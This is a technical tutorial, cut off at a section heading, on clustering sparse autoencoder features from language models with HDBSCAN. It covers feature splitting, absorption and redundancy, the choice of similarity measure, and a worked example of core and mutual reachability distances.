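# Clustering sparse autoencoder features into subconcepts with HDBSCAN

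## What sparse autoencoder features are and why related ones appear together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, because a single feature often has a readable meaning. For example, one feature activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in code. A dictionary can hold thousands or millions of features, many of them closely related. Clustering groups the related ones, in the hope that each group represents a subconcept, a property broader than any one feature in it and narrower than a whole topic. HDBSCAN is one clustering algorithm that looks for groups at many levels of density,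 keeps the most persistent ones and leaves the other points unassigned.

Whether any of this can work depends on why the relatives exist in the first place.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it has a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole model. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own output, so at any depth it contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Some SAEs work on the residual stream, and others work on the neurons inside a single layer.

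Trying to interpret individual neurons mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network's representing more properties than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that tracks thousands of properties in that space has to let their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping property that is present.

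The damage stays small as long as most properties are absent from most inputs and the readout is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible case, two properties stored in one dimension. As the two become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained.

### The SAE equations

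Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each of the $m$ features, where $m$ is normally much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then adds up one direction per active feature to get the reconstruction:

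$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training lowers a loss with two terms, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give as the basic form:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations. The decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ here have length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

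In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

Each feature has an activation and a decoder direction. The activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a number that varies with the input and measures how much the feature contributes on that token. The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is fixed and determines what the feature contributes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can share a direction and never fire together,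 or fire in perfect synchrony along perpendicular directions, with exact reconstruction in both cases. "Related" can therefore mean that features have similar directions or that they fire together, so anyone clustering them must first choose a similarity measure.

### Feature splitting

Clustering SAE features builds on the observation of feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues described it in October 2023, after training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, the encoding that turns binary data into strings of letters and digits, and it seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three base64 features. One preferred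 letters and another preferred digits. By decoding the third feature's top examples, they found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ASCII text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

The split features also lie close together. Bricken and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from all three dictionaries and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together when mapping high-dimensional points to a few dimensions. Base64 features formed one tight cluster, Arabic-script features formed another, and features from other specific contexts formed many more. In the original space, similar features had small angles between their decoder directions.

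This surprised the team because feature directions in their earlier toy models repelled one another and spread out roughly evenly. Features in a clump may fire together, or they may have similar effects on the output, and the team suspected that the second explanation mattered more. For example, the digit feature for base64 predicts nearly the same next tokens as the letter feature, except for digits, because the tokenizer would usually have merged two adjacent digits into one token. If that explanation is right, a cluster of decoder directions is primarily a group of features with similar effects on the model's output, and their shared topic is secondary.

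Bricken and colleagues traced three features for technical prose through successively larger dictionaries, linking two features wherever the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded about 0.4. Features split as the dictionaries grew, but they also merged, so a narrow feature can derive from two broad ones. An algorithm that puts each feature in at most one cluster can keep only one of those two relationships.

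Half a year later, Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in a far larger model. A "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with one million features became two features in the SAE with four million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The features with decoder directions nearest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

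Later work has made the interpretation of both results less certain. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has some ideal set of fine-grained features, which a larger dictionary resolves better. But the loss function alone can also cause splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, where the true number of features is two by construction. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, over most of the penalty weights they tried. In GPT-2 small, an early open language model from OpenAI, Makelov and colleagues also found that a simple either-or attribute, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread across at least ten features. Each feature fired on its own small set of prompts, and the sets had no discernible meaning.

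If the distinctions among closely related features are sometimes artefacts, then not every narrow feature is significant. This would support clustering, because the group would be more trustworthy than the individual features in it.

Other splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and a user might reasonably want either the pair or their sum. To detect a split when the broad property is known in advance, they proposed training a classifier on the best k features, adding one more, and checking whether accuracy jumps. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies this test with a threshold of 0.03 on the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The test requires a labelled property, which somebody exploring an unfamiliar dictionary lacks.

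*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split as a broad unit that roughly equals the union of several narrow ones with almost no overlap. In a pure split, the narrow units therefore hardly ever fire on the same token. The paper defines a feature family as several units that tend to activate together. Someone searching for groups of features could be looking for either.

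### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to spot than splitting because it hides one of the pieces. Chanin and colleagues studied a first-letter spelling task in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using ready-made SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. In one of these SAEs, a feature looked like a clean detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on many tokens beginning with S but did not fire on "short", where a different feature dedicated to that word in its various spellings fired instead.

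To test whether the "short" feature carried the missing information, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that separates words starting with S from other words. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's value. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Switching it off badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

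The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a general property has direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ and a specific one has perpendicular direction $\mathbf{w}_2$, both of length one, and the specific property occurs only together with the general one. An SAE with one feature for each has to fire both to reconstruct a token that has both properties, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the specific feature's decoder direction instead points along $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$, that feature alone can reconstruct the token exactly while the general feature stays off, which lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41.

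Chanin and colleagues also saw this in training. They built data from four properties in a 50-dimensional space. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When one property occurred only in the presence of another, the feature for the general property did not fire whenever the feature for the specific one did.

It is harder to say how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Shi and colleagues point out that the measured rates, up to about 0.35 on average, depend on hand-set thresholds and come only from the spelling task.

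Absorption can make a cluster miss part of its concept even when the cluster looks coherent. In the idealized case above, the general and specific features have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so most methods that compare directions would link them. But the real "short" feature mostly represents the word "short" and points only slightly toward the letter S, so these methods are unlikely to put it in an S group. Methods that look for features firing together have the same problem, because the main S feature doesn't fire on the tokens where the "short" feature does.

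### Redundancy and curved structures

Features may form groups because a broad feature has split into narrower ones, because some features are redundant, or because many features together cover one curved structure.

Redundancy means that distinct features have nearly identical decoder directions. Zhang and Wang expect it when a dictionary has more features than the layer has concepts. The basic loss also does nothing to remove an exact duplicate. If two features share a direction and divide an activation of 10 into 6 and 4, the reconstruction and the penalty are unchanged. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of total activation were more redundant than the rest and harder to interpret.

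*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how much structure the features in such groups share. It clusters the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, keeps clusters of more than three, and counts the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each cluster's variance. The median ratio of cluster size to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. A handful of unrelated, mutually perpendicular vectors would score about 1.25 to 1.3, because the count leaves out the last 20% of the variance. The GPT-2 clusters are clearly more compact than that and the Mistral clusters modestly so, but a typical cluster in either model is still far from repeating a single direction.

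Concepts such as the days of the week can lie along a loop in activation space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE may cover a curved shape like this with many features that each respond to part of it.

### Grouping without retraining

The task is to recover the broader unit behind a set of related features in an existing SAE. One alternative is retraining. A smaller dictionary gives coarser features, and Bricken and colleagues suggested using one to summarize a larger dictionary. Newer proposals change the training itself. *C²R* (2026) penalizes spreading one property over several features, and *Tree SAE* trains a hierarchical dictionary.

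However, training SAEs takes a lot of compute. The Gemma Scope collection took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to figures compiled by Shi and colleagues. A new SAE also has new features, so any labels, dashboards and experiments based on the old ones have to be redone. A built-in hierarchy is also partly an assumption. Shi and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, have a hierarchy by design, which doesn't show that the model uses it. Clustering also makes assumptions, but rerunning it under different ones takes little compute.

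The most ordinary reason to group features is to make them easier to label. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had roughly 12 million features that fired at all, and they left how to explore so many as an open problem. If eleven features all concern San Francisco, a shared label with a note on each feature is easier to use than eleven labels scattered through a list of millions.

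Groups of features may also be more reproducible than individual features. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, some features don't reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that these unstable features matter little individually but concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs.

Overlooking a related feature does the most harm when someone intervenes on the model. For example, switching off only the main S feature to erase "starts with S" from the Gemma model will leave the letter intact for "short". Steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations as it runs, has a similar problem on curved structures. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing along a single feature there moves the activations off the curve, and that this is one reason steering with individual features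 is so often brittle.

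## Choosing how to measure similarity between features

HDBSCAN groups items by the distances between them. For SAE features, the distance can be computed from their decoder directions, when they fire, how they change the model's output, or written explanations of them. What a cluster means depends on this choice.

### Decoder directions

The simplest candidate is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. Both have length one, so the cosine is just their dot product:

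$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Computing cosine similarities requires only the SAE's weights, so there is no need to run the language model on any text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained several SAEs on GPT-2 small, including one with 49,152 features in a 768-dimensional space. That SAE has about 1.2 billion pairs of features, which a graphics card can process in seconds. Memory is a tighter limit, because the full table of cosines takes nearly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For much larger dictionaries, storing only each feature's nearest neighbours is more practical.

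*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that decoder cosine similarity doesn't show whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. Two features can jointly activate a third feature in a later layer, even when each has a low cosine similarity with it, if their combined contributions move the residual stream into the region where the third feature fires.

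A decoder direction can also match its target exactly while its feature almost never fires. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and in a TopK SAE other features may nearly always have larger activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.657, pooled over two SAEs, between a decoder direction's cosine similarity to its target and how specific the effect was when the feature was switched off. A good match in direction therefore only partly predicted what the feature did.

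### Co-activation

Measures of co-activation compare when features fire. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens. The uncentred cosine treats each feature's activations across the corpus as one long vector:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, because activations are never negative. Pearson correlation subtracts each feature's mean activation $\mu$ first and divides by the standard deviations $\sigma$:

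$$r(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i-\mu_i)(f_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Jaccard overlap ignores the size of the activations. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, it is the share of tokens with either feature that have both:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

The choice of measure matters most for features that fire often. Suppose two unrelated features each fire with activation 1 on a random half of all tokens. Their uncentred cosine is 0.5 and their Jaccard overlap is 0.33, while their Pearson correlation is 0. If each fires on a random 1% of tokens instead, all three values are close to 0.

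Jaccard overlap is also low whenever one feature is much rarer than the other. If a broad feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one fires on 100 of those tokens, the overlap is 0.1, although the narrow feature never fires without the broad one. If all the nonzero activations are equal, the uncentred cosine is 0.32.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used another measure, pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two features fire together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

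$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Pointwise mutual information favours rare features. Two features that always fire together score about 10 bits if they fire on one token in a thousand, but only 3.3 bits if they fire on one in ten.

All of these measures require running the model and the SAE over a corpus. Kendiukhov used about 4 million positions per layer with 32 active features at each, which gives 496 pairs per position and about 2 billion pair counts per layer. The stored activations took up 18.7 gigabytes per layer. This is manageable, but rare features still have little data, since a feature that fires once per million tokens would appear about four times in such a corpus.

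The choice of corpus can also change co-activation similarities, but it doesn't affect decoder cosines. Suvorikova and colleagues used co-activation to compare SAEs that differed only in their random start, first on children's stories about animals, then on ones about family. In a very small language model, the average mismatch between the SAEs was 2.6% larger on the family stories. In three larger models, the difference between topics was indistinguishable from zero. But an average over a whole dictionary can hide changes in individual features. In the small model, the correspondence between particular features shifted with the topic in 91 of 120 tests.

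### Effects on the output and written explanations

To compare features by what they do, one can switch each off and record how the output changes. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, which turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into logits, the raw scores for the next token. Switching off feature $i$ changes the logits by

$$\mathbf{e}_i(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

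Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the uncentred cosine between these changes:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert^2}}$$

This takes far more compute than co-activation. It requires another run through the remaining layers for every active feature on every token, and the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features has about 42 active features per token. Kendiukhov's main experiment on switching features off covered 50 of the 4,608 features in a single layer.

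A linear approximation is cheaper, and it makes the relationship between the measures explicit. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that describes how much each logit changes when each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$ changes slightly. For small changes, $\mathbf{e}_i \approx -f_i J\mathbf{d}_i$. If $J$ is the same for every token, the numerator becomes $\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(J\mathbf{d}_i \cdot J\mathbf{d}_j)$. The denominator separates in the same way, which leaves

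$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(i,j) = \rho(i,j)\cdot\frac{J\mathbf{d}_i \cdot J\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert J\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert J\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

Causal similarity is then co-activation multiplied by the cosine of the decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. That transformation can completely change the angle between them. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two perpendicular directions with identical effects, and two nearly parallel directions (with a cosine of 0.98, for example) with exactly opposite effects, because $J$ erases the part they share. These are constructed examples, so they don't show that such cases are common. In a real model, $J$ also varies from token to token, so the formula is only approximate.

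If two features never fire on the same token, at least one of the two changes is zero on every token, so their causal similarity is exactly 0, even if their decoder directions would have the same effect wherever they were added.

Detecting that kind of equivalence requires adding both directions to the same activations. Zhang and Wang did this for two features in an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M. One feature fires in contexts with a definite article and the other in contexts with a possessive such as "whose". They fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively and fired together on only 7, a Jaccard overlap of 0.019, while their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction at equal strength on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, the resulting changes in the output had a cosine of 0.94. This is only one pair, but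 it shows that features can be almost interchangeable as interventions and still have a causal similarity near zero because they rarely fire together.

The remaining option is to compare written explanations. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and explains what they have in common. An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the explanations are. This takes at least one language-model call per feature, in addition to the run that collects the passages. Vague or wrong explanations distort the result. Explanations used to form the clusters also can't serve as an independent check on them. Zhang and Wang found that explanations become more similar as decoder cosine rises, but the rank correlation was only 0.42.

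### Monday and Tuesday

Suvorikova and colleagues' proof that direction and co-activation are independent relies on artificial cases. In one, two features share a decoder direction, but one activates only when a signal is weak and the other only when it is strong, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. In another, two features have perpendicular directions but always activate together, so their cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

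Weekdays are a more natural example of a shared direction. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for the word "Monday" and another for "Tuesday". Each decoder direction has a component of 0.9 along a common weekday direction, and their remainders are perpendicular. The decoder cosine is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the features never fire on the same token because no token is both words.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. "Monday" occurs once in each of 500 documents and "Tuesday" once in each of 400, and 200 documents contain both. Every nonzero activation equals 1. Counting by document means giving a feature the value 1 for each document in which it fires and 0 for the rest, then applying the same formulas to documents instead of tokens.

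| Measure | By token | By document |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred cosine | 0 | 0.45 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.00004 | 0.42 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0 | 0.29 |
| Pointwise mutual information | −∞ | 3.3 |

The features look unrelated when compared by token but are clearly related when compared by document. Both results are correct, because only one of the two words can occupy a given position, but they tend to occur in the same texts.

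The document version requires pooling each feature's activations over the document before multiplying them. Multiplying the activations token by token and then averaging the products within each document still gives 0 for this pair.

Counting by document can make unrelated features look similar. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in almost every 1,000-token document, so any two such features will have a document Jaccard overlap close to 1. Pearson correlation corrects for this, and counting over a shorter window, such as a paragraph, reduces it.

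### How the measures relate in trained SAEs

In principle, any combination of direction and co-activation is possible, but trained SAEs might still show a regular pattern. Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosine over the activation cosine that Bricken and colleagues had used, partly because it takes less computation and partly because it captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction. To see how much the choice mattered, they compared the two measures on two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Where the decoder cosine was above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.87).

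That close fit comes from matching features across two dictionaries. SAEs trained on the same activations often learn the same feature, and the two copies naturally share a direction and a firing pattern. Leask and colleagues show one such match with a cosine similarity of 0.99. When features are clustered within a single dictionary, similar directions may instead belong to features that fire on separate sets of tokens.

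In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealized model of splitting, a parent feature in one SAE corresponds to several children in a larger one. They all have the same direction, and each child fires on its own share of the parent's tokens. A child with a quarter of the parent's total squared activation has a co-activation of 0.5 with the parent but 0 with each of its siblings. The larger dictionary contains only the children, so clustering it by token-level co-activation would fail to group them.

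Zhang and Wang examined pairs of features with similar decoder directions in real dictionaries and found that 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions lay largely within the other's. High decoder cosine within one SAE is therefore a weak indicator of whether two features fire together.

The same cosine similarity can also mean different things in different SAEs. Leask and colleagues used exploratory analysis to choose a cutoff for treating two features as counterparts, and settled on 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

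### How much decoder directions overlap

Most pairs of decoder directions in a trained SAE are close to perpendicular. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions at each layer. The mean cosine between pairs was 0.0007, but positive and negative values cancel in that average. The mean absolute cosine was also low, between 0.033 and 0.040 depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions. UMAP plots of the decoder directions showed no structure.

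The mean cosine alone is weak evidence about clusters, because it would still be about 0.0007 if every feature had five relatives at a cosine of 0.6 and were perpendicular to all the rest. The structureless maps and a comparison with co-activation are better evidence. Kendiukhov linked features with high pointwise mutual information and applied a graph-clustering method, which found 6 to 12 modules per layer, many with a recognizable biological theme such as the cell cycle. Decoder cosines were only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them, so clustering the decoder directions would have missed these modules almost entirely.

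This gives some reason to be wary of decoder cosine, but the evidence is limited. Each module contains hundreds of features, so the modules are much broader than the families that splitting produces. Kendiukhov also cautions that with so few modules covering nearly every feature, sharing a module may be almost unavoidable. The result also comes from Geneformer, which is not a language model. Bricken and colleagues did find tight clusters in their map of a language model's features, but they had pooled three dictionaries, and including several versions of the same feature may have made the clusters tighter.

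Density-based clustering depends more on close neighbours than on the average pair. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour to look for signs that many features cover a single curved structure, which should produce cosines close to 1. In Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the nearest-neighbour cosines were well above what random directions would give, but few were extremely high. In an SAE with 7,680 features for the image classifier Inception-v1, a substantial fraction of the cosines were extremely high. Michaud and colleagues note that these features could be duplicates, so the result doesn't establish that they cover a curved structure.

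Decoder directions in language-model SAEs have neighbours, but mostly at moderate cosine similarities. Clustering them means finding loose groups in a space where most points are nearly equidistant.

### Preparing the features

Decoder directions should have length one before any distance calculation. Many clustering tools use Euclidean distance, and for unit vectors it follows directly from the cosine:

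$$\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j)$$

Once feature directions are rescaled to unit length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.77, and a cosine of 0 to 1.41. Without rescaling, two features that point the same way but differ in length would count as distant. Multiplying each feature's activations by the original length of its direction keeps the reconstruction unchanged. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the same conversion from similarity to distance works for the uncentred cosine and for causal similarity, because both are cosines between unit vectors in a suitable space.

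Dead features, which never fire, should be removed next. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they checked, all of those neighbours were dead across more than 250 million tokens. If dead features are left in, a clustering algorithm could return these pairs as the tightest groups in the dictionary. Co-activation measures require removing them, because the formulas divide by zero when a feature never fires. Identifying dead features takes a large corpus, since a rare feature will look dead in a small one.

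Dense features need separate treatment. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the term for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They found that such features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both ends of one line. To detect the pairs, Sun and colleagues give each feature a score based on its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$ and its decoder direction:

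$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

If both cosines are near −1, their product is near 1. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-identical features would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs among the dense features.

Decoder cosine places the members of an opposite pair as far apart as possible, even though they represent the two directions of one line. Taking the absolute value of every cosine would bring them together, but it would also merge any other features with opposite directions, including ones that a user wants to keep apart. A narrower remedy is to find the pairs with the score, cluster only one member of each and record the other as its opposite. For co-activation, the larger problem is frequency, because a dense feature overlaps with almost every other feature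 under uncentred cosine. Setting dense features aside avoids this, but they aren't necessarily noise. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, few dense features appeared, which suggests that dense features reflect something real in the model. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, for example.

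Zhang and Wang argue against clustering the encoder weights, even though these determine when a feature fires. A transformer's activations all lie close to a common mean direction, so a feature whose encoder vector pointed near that direction would fire on almost every token. To keep features sparse, training pushes the encoder vectors to be nearly perpendicular to the mean, whatever the features represent. The training loss also discourages similar encoders, because two features that always fire together at the same strength could merge into one at a lower sparsity penalty. The basic loss doesn't directly penalize similar decoder directions. Related features can therefore have quite different encoder vectors, and the article and possessive features in Pythia had an encoder cosine similarity of only 0.21.

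The cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder weights varies between SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean of 0.57 in an SAE trained on text embeddings, with lower values for features that had close neighbours. This is probably because the encoder has to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, which moves its weights away from the direction they share. Encoder weights would then be least reliable for the related features that clustering is meant to group.

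### Which measure to use

Decoder cosine is the natural choice for finding features that add similar things to the residual stream, and it takes the least compute. It can recover the siblings of a split feature even if they never fire together. Token-level co-activation is suited to finding features that the model uses at the same moment, such as the parts of one computation, and it will separate the features for Monday and Tuesday. Document-level co-activation, preferably measured with Pearson correlation, groups features by topic.

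If the purpose is to intervene on the model, the relevant comparison is between the effects of adding each direction to the same activations. This takes too much compute for every pair in a large dictionary, but it is feasible for a few candidate groups already found with a less compute-intensive measure. Explanation similarity is mainly useful for organizing an existing list of labels.

Fewer similarity measures are suitable if each cluster will be represented by its centroid. The centroid is the average of the members' decoder directions, so it represents them well only if those directions are similar. If nine features share a topic but have mutually perpendicular directions, their centroid has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with each of them.

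## How HDBSCAN forms clusters and sets points aside as noise

*Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced HDBSCAN, which builds on DBSCAN, an older algorithm that uses one fixed density threshold to find regions where points are crowded together. *hdbscan* (McInnes, Healy and Astels, 2017) describes the standard implementation, a Python library.

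HDBSCAN treats the points as samples from an unknown probability density. At a density level λ, a cluster is a connected region where the density is at least λ. As λ rises, each region shrinks until it either splits into smaller regions or disappears. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) presents HDBSCAN as a way to approximate, from a finite sample, the tree formed by these splits and then select the branches that persist longest.

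Ten vectors are enough to work through every step by hand. They have length one and lie in a plane, at these angles in degrees:

- group A: 0, 2 and 4
- group B: 14, 16 and 18
- group L, which is looser: 60, 80 and 100
- a single vector at 170

The distance between two vectors is the angle between them. The minimum cluster size is 3.

### Distances between unit vectors

Euclidean distance is the usual choice for real decoder directions. For unit vectors at an angle θ, its square is 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2(1 − cos θ), so it ranks pairs in the same order as the angle and the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ. HDBSCAN builds its tree only by comparing distances, so all three measures produce the same tree. They can still lead to different clusters, because the later scoring step depends on the sizes of the distances.

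Campello and colleagues define HDBSCAN for a metric, a distance for which going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Cosine distance breaks this rule, so it is not a metric. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine distance of 1, but going through the vector halfway between them gives 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586.

### Core distance and mutual reachability distance

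DBSCAN requires a radius ε and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within ε of it. DBSCAN links core points that are within ε of each other, and each connected set of them forms a cluster. The original algorithm also attaches border points, which are non-core points within ε of a core point. Campello and colleagues use a stricter version called DBSCAN*, which counts border points as noise.

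HDBSCAN avoids fixing ε by computing the smallest radius at which each point would become a core point. This is the core distance:

$$\mathrm{core}_k(x) = \text{distance from } x \text{ to its } k\text{th nearest neighbour}$$

The setting k is called minimum samples. Campello and colleagues count the point itself as its first neighbour, but the definition in the hdbscan documentation excludes it. The example uses the second-nearest other point, so k is 2 in the library and 3 in the original paper.

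| Angle | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 90 |

A small core distance means that a point has close neighbours, so 1/core distance is a rough estimate of the local density. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between each pair of points with their mutual reachability distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

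The mutual reachability distance between two points is the smallest radius at which both are core points and lie within that radius of each other. For the vectors at 4 and 14 degrees, it equals their original distance of 10 degrees, because both have core distances of 4. The distance between the vectors at 60 and 80 degrees increases from 20 to 40 degrees, and the distance between those at 100 and 170 degrees increases from 70 to 90.

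Pushing isolated points away makes the next step, single linkage, less sensitive to noise. Single linkage joins groups through their closest pair of points, so one stray point between two groups can merge them too early. If k is too small, isolated points are no longer pushed away. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes that setting k to 0 leaves the original distances unchanged and reduces HDBSCAN to ordinary single linkage. Setting k to 1 has the same effect if a point isn't counted as its own neighbour, because the distance to its nearest neighbour is never greater than the distance to any other point.

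### The spanning tree and the hierarchy

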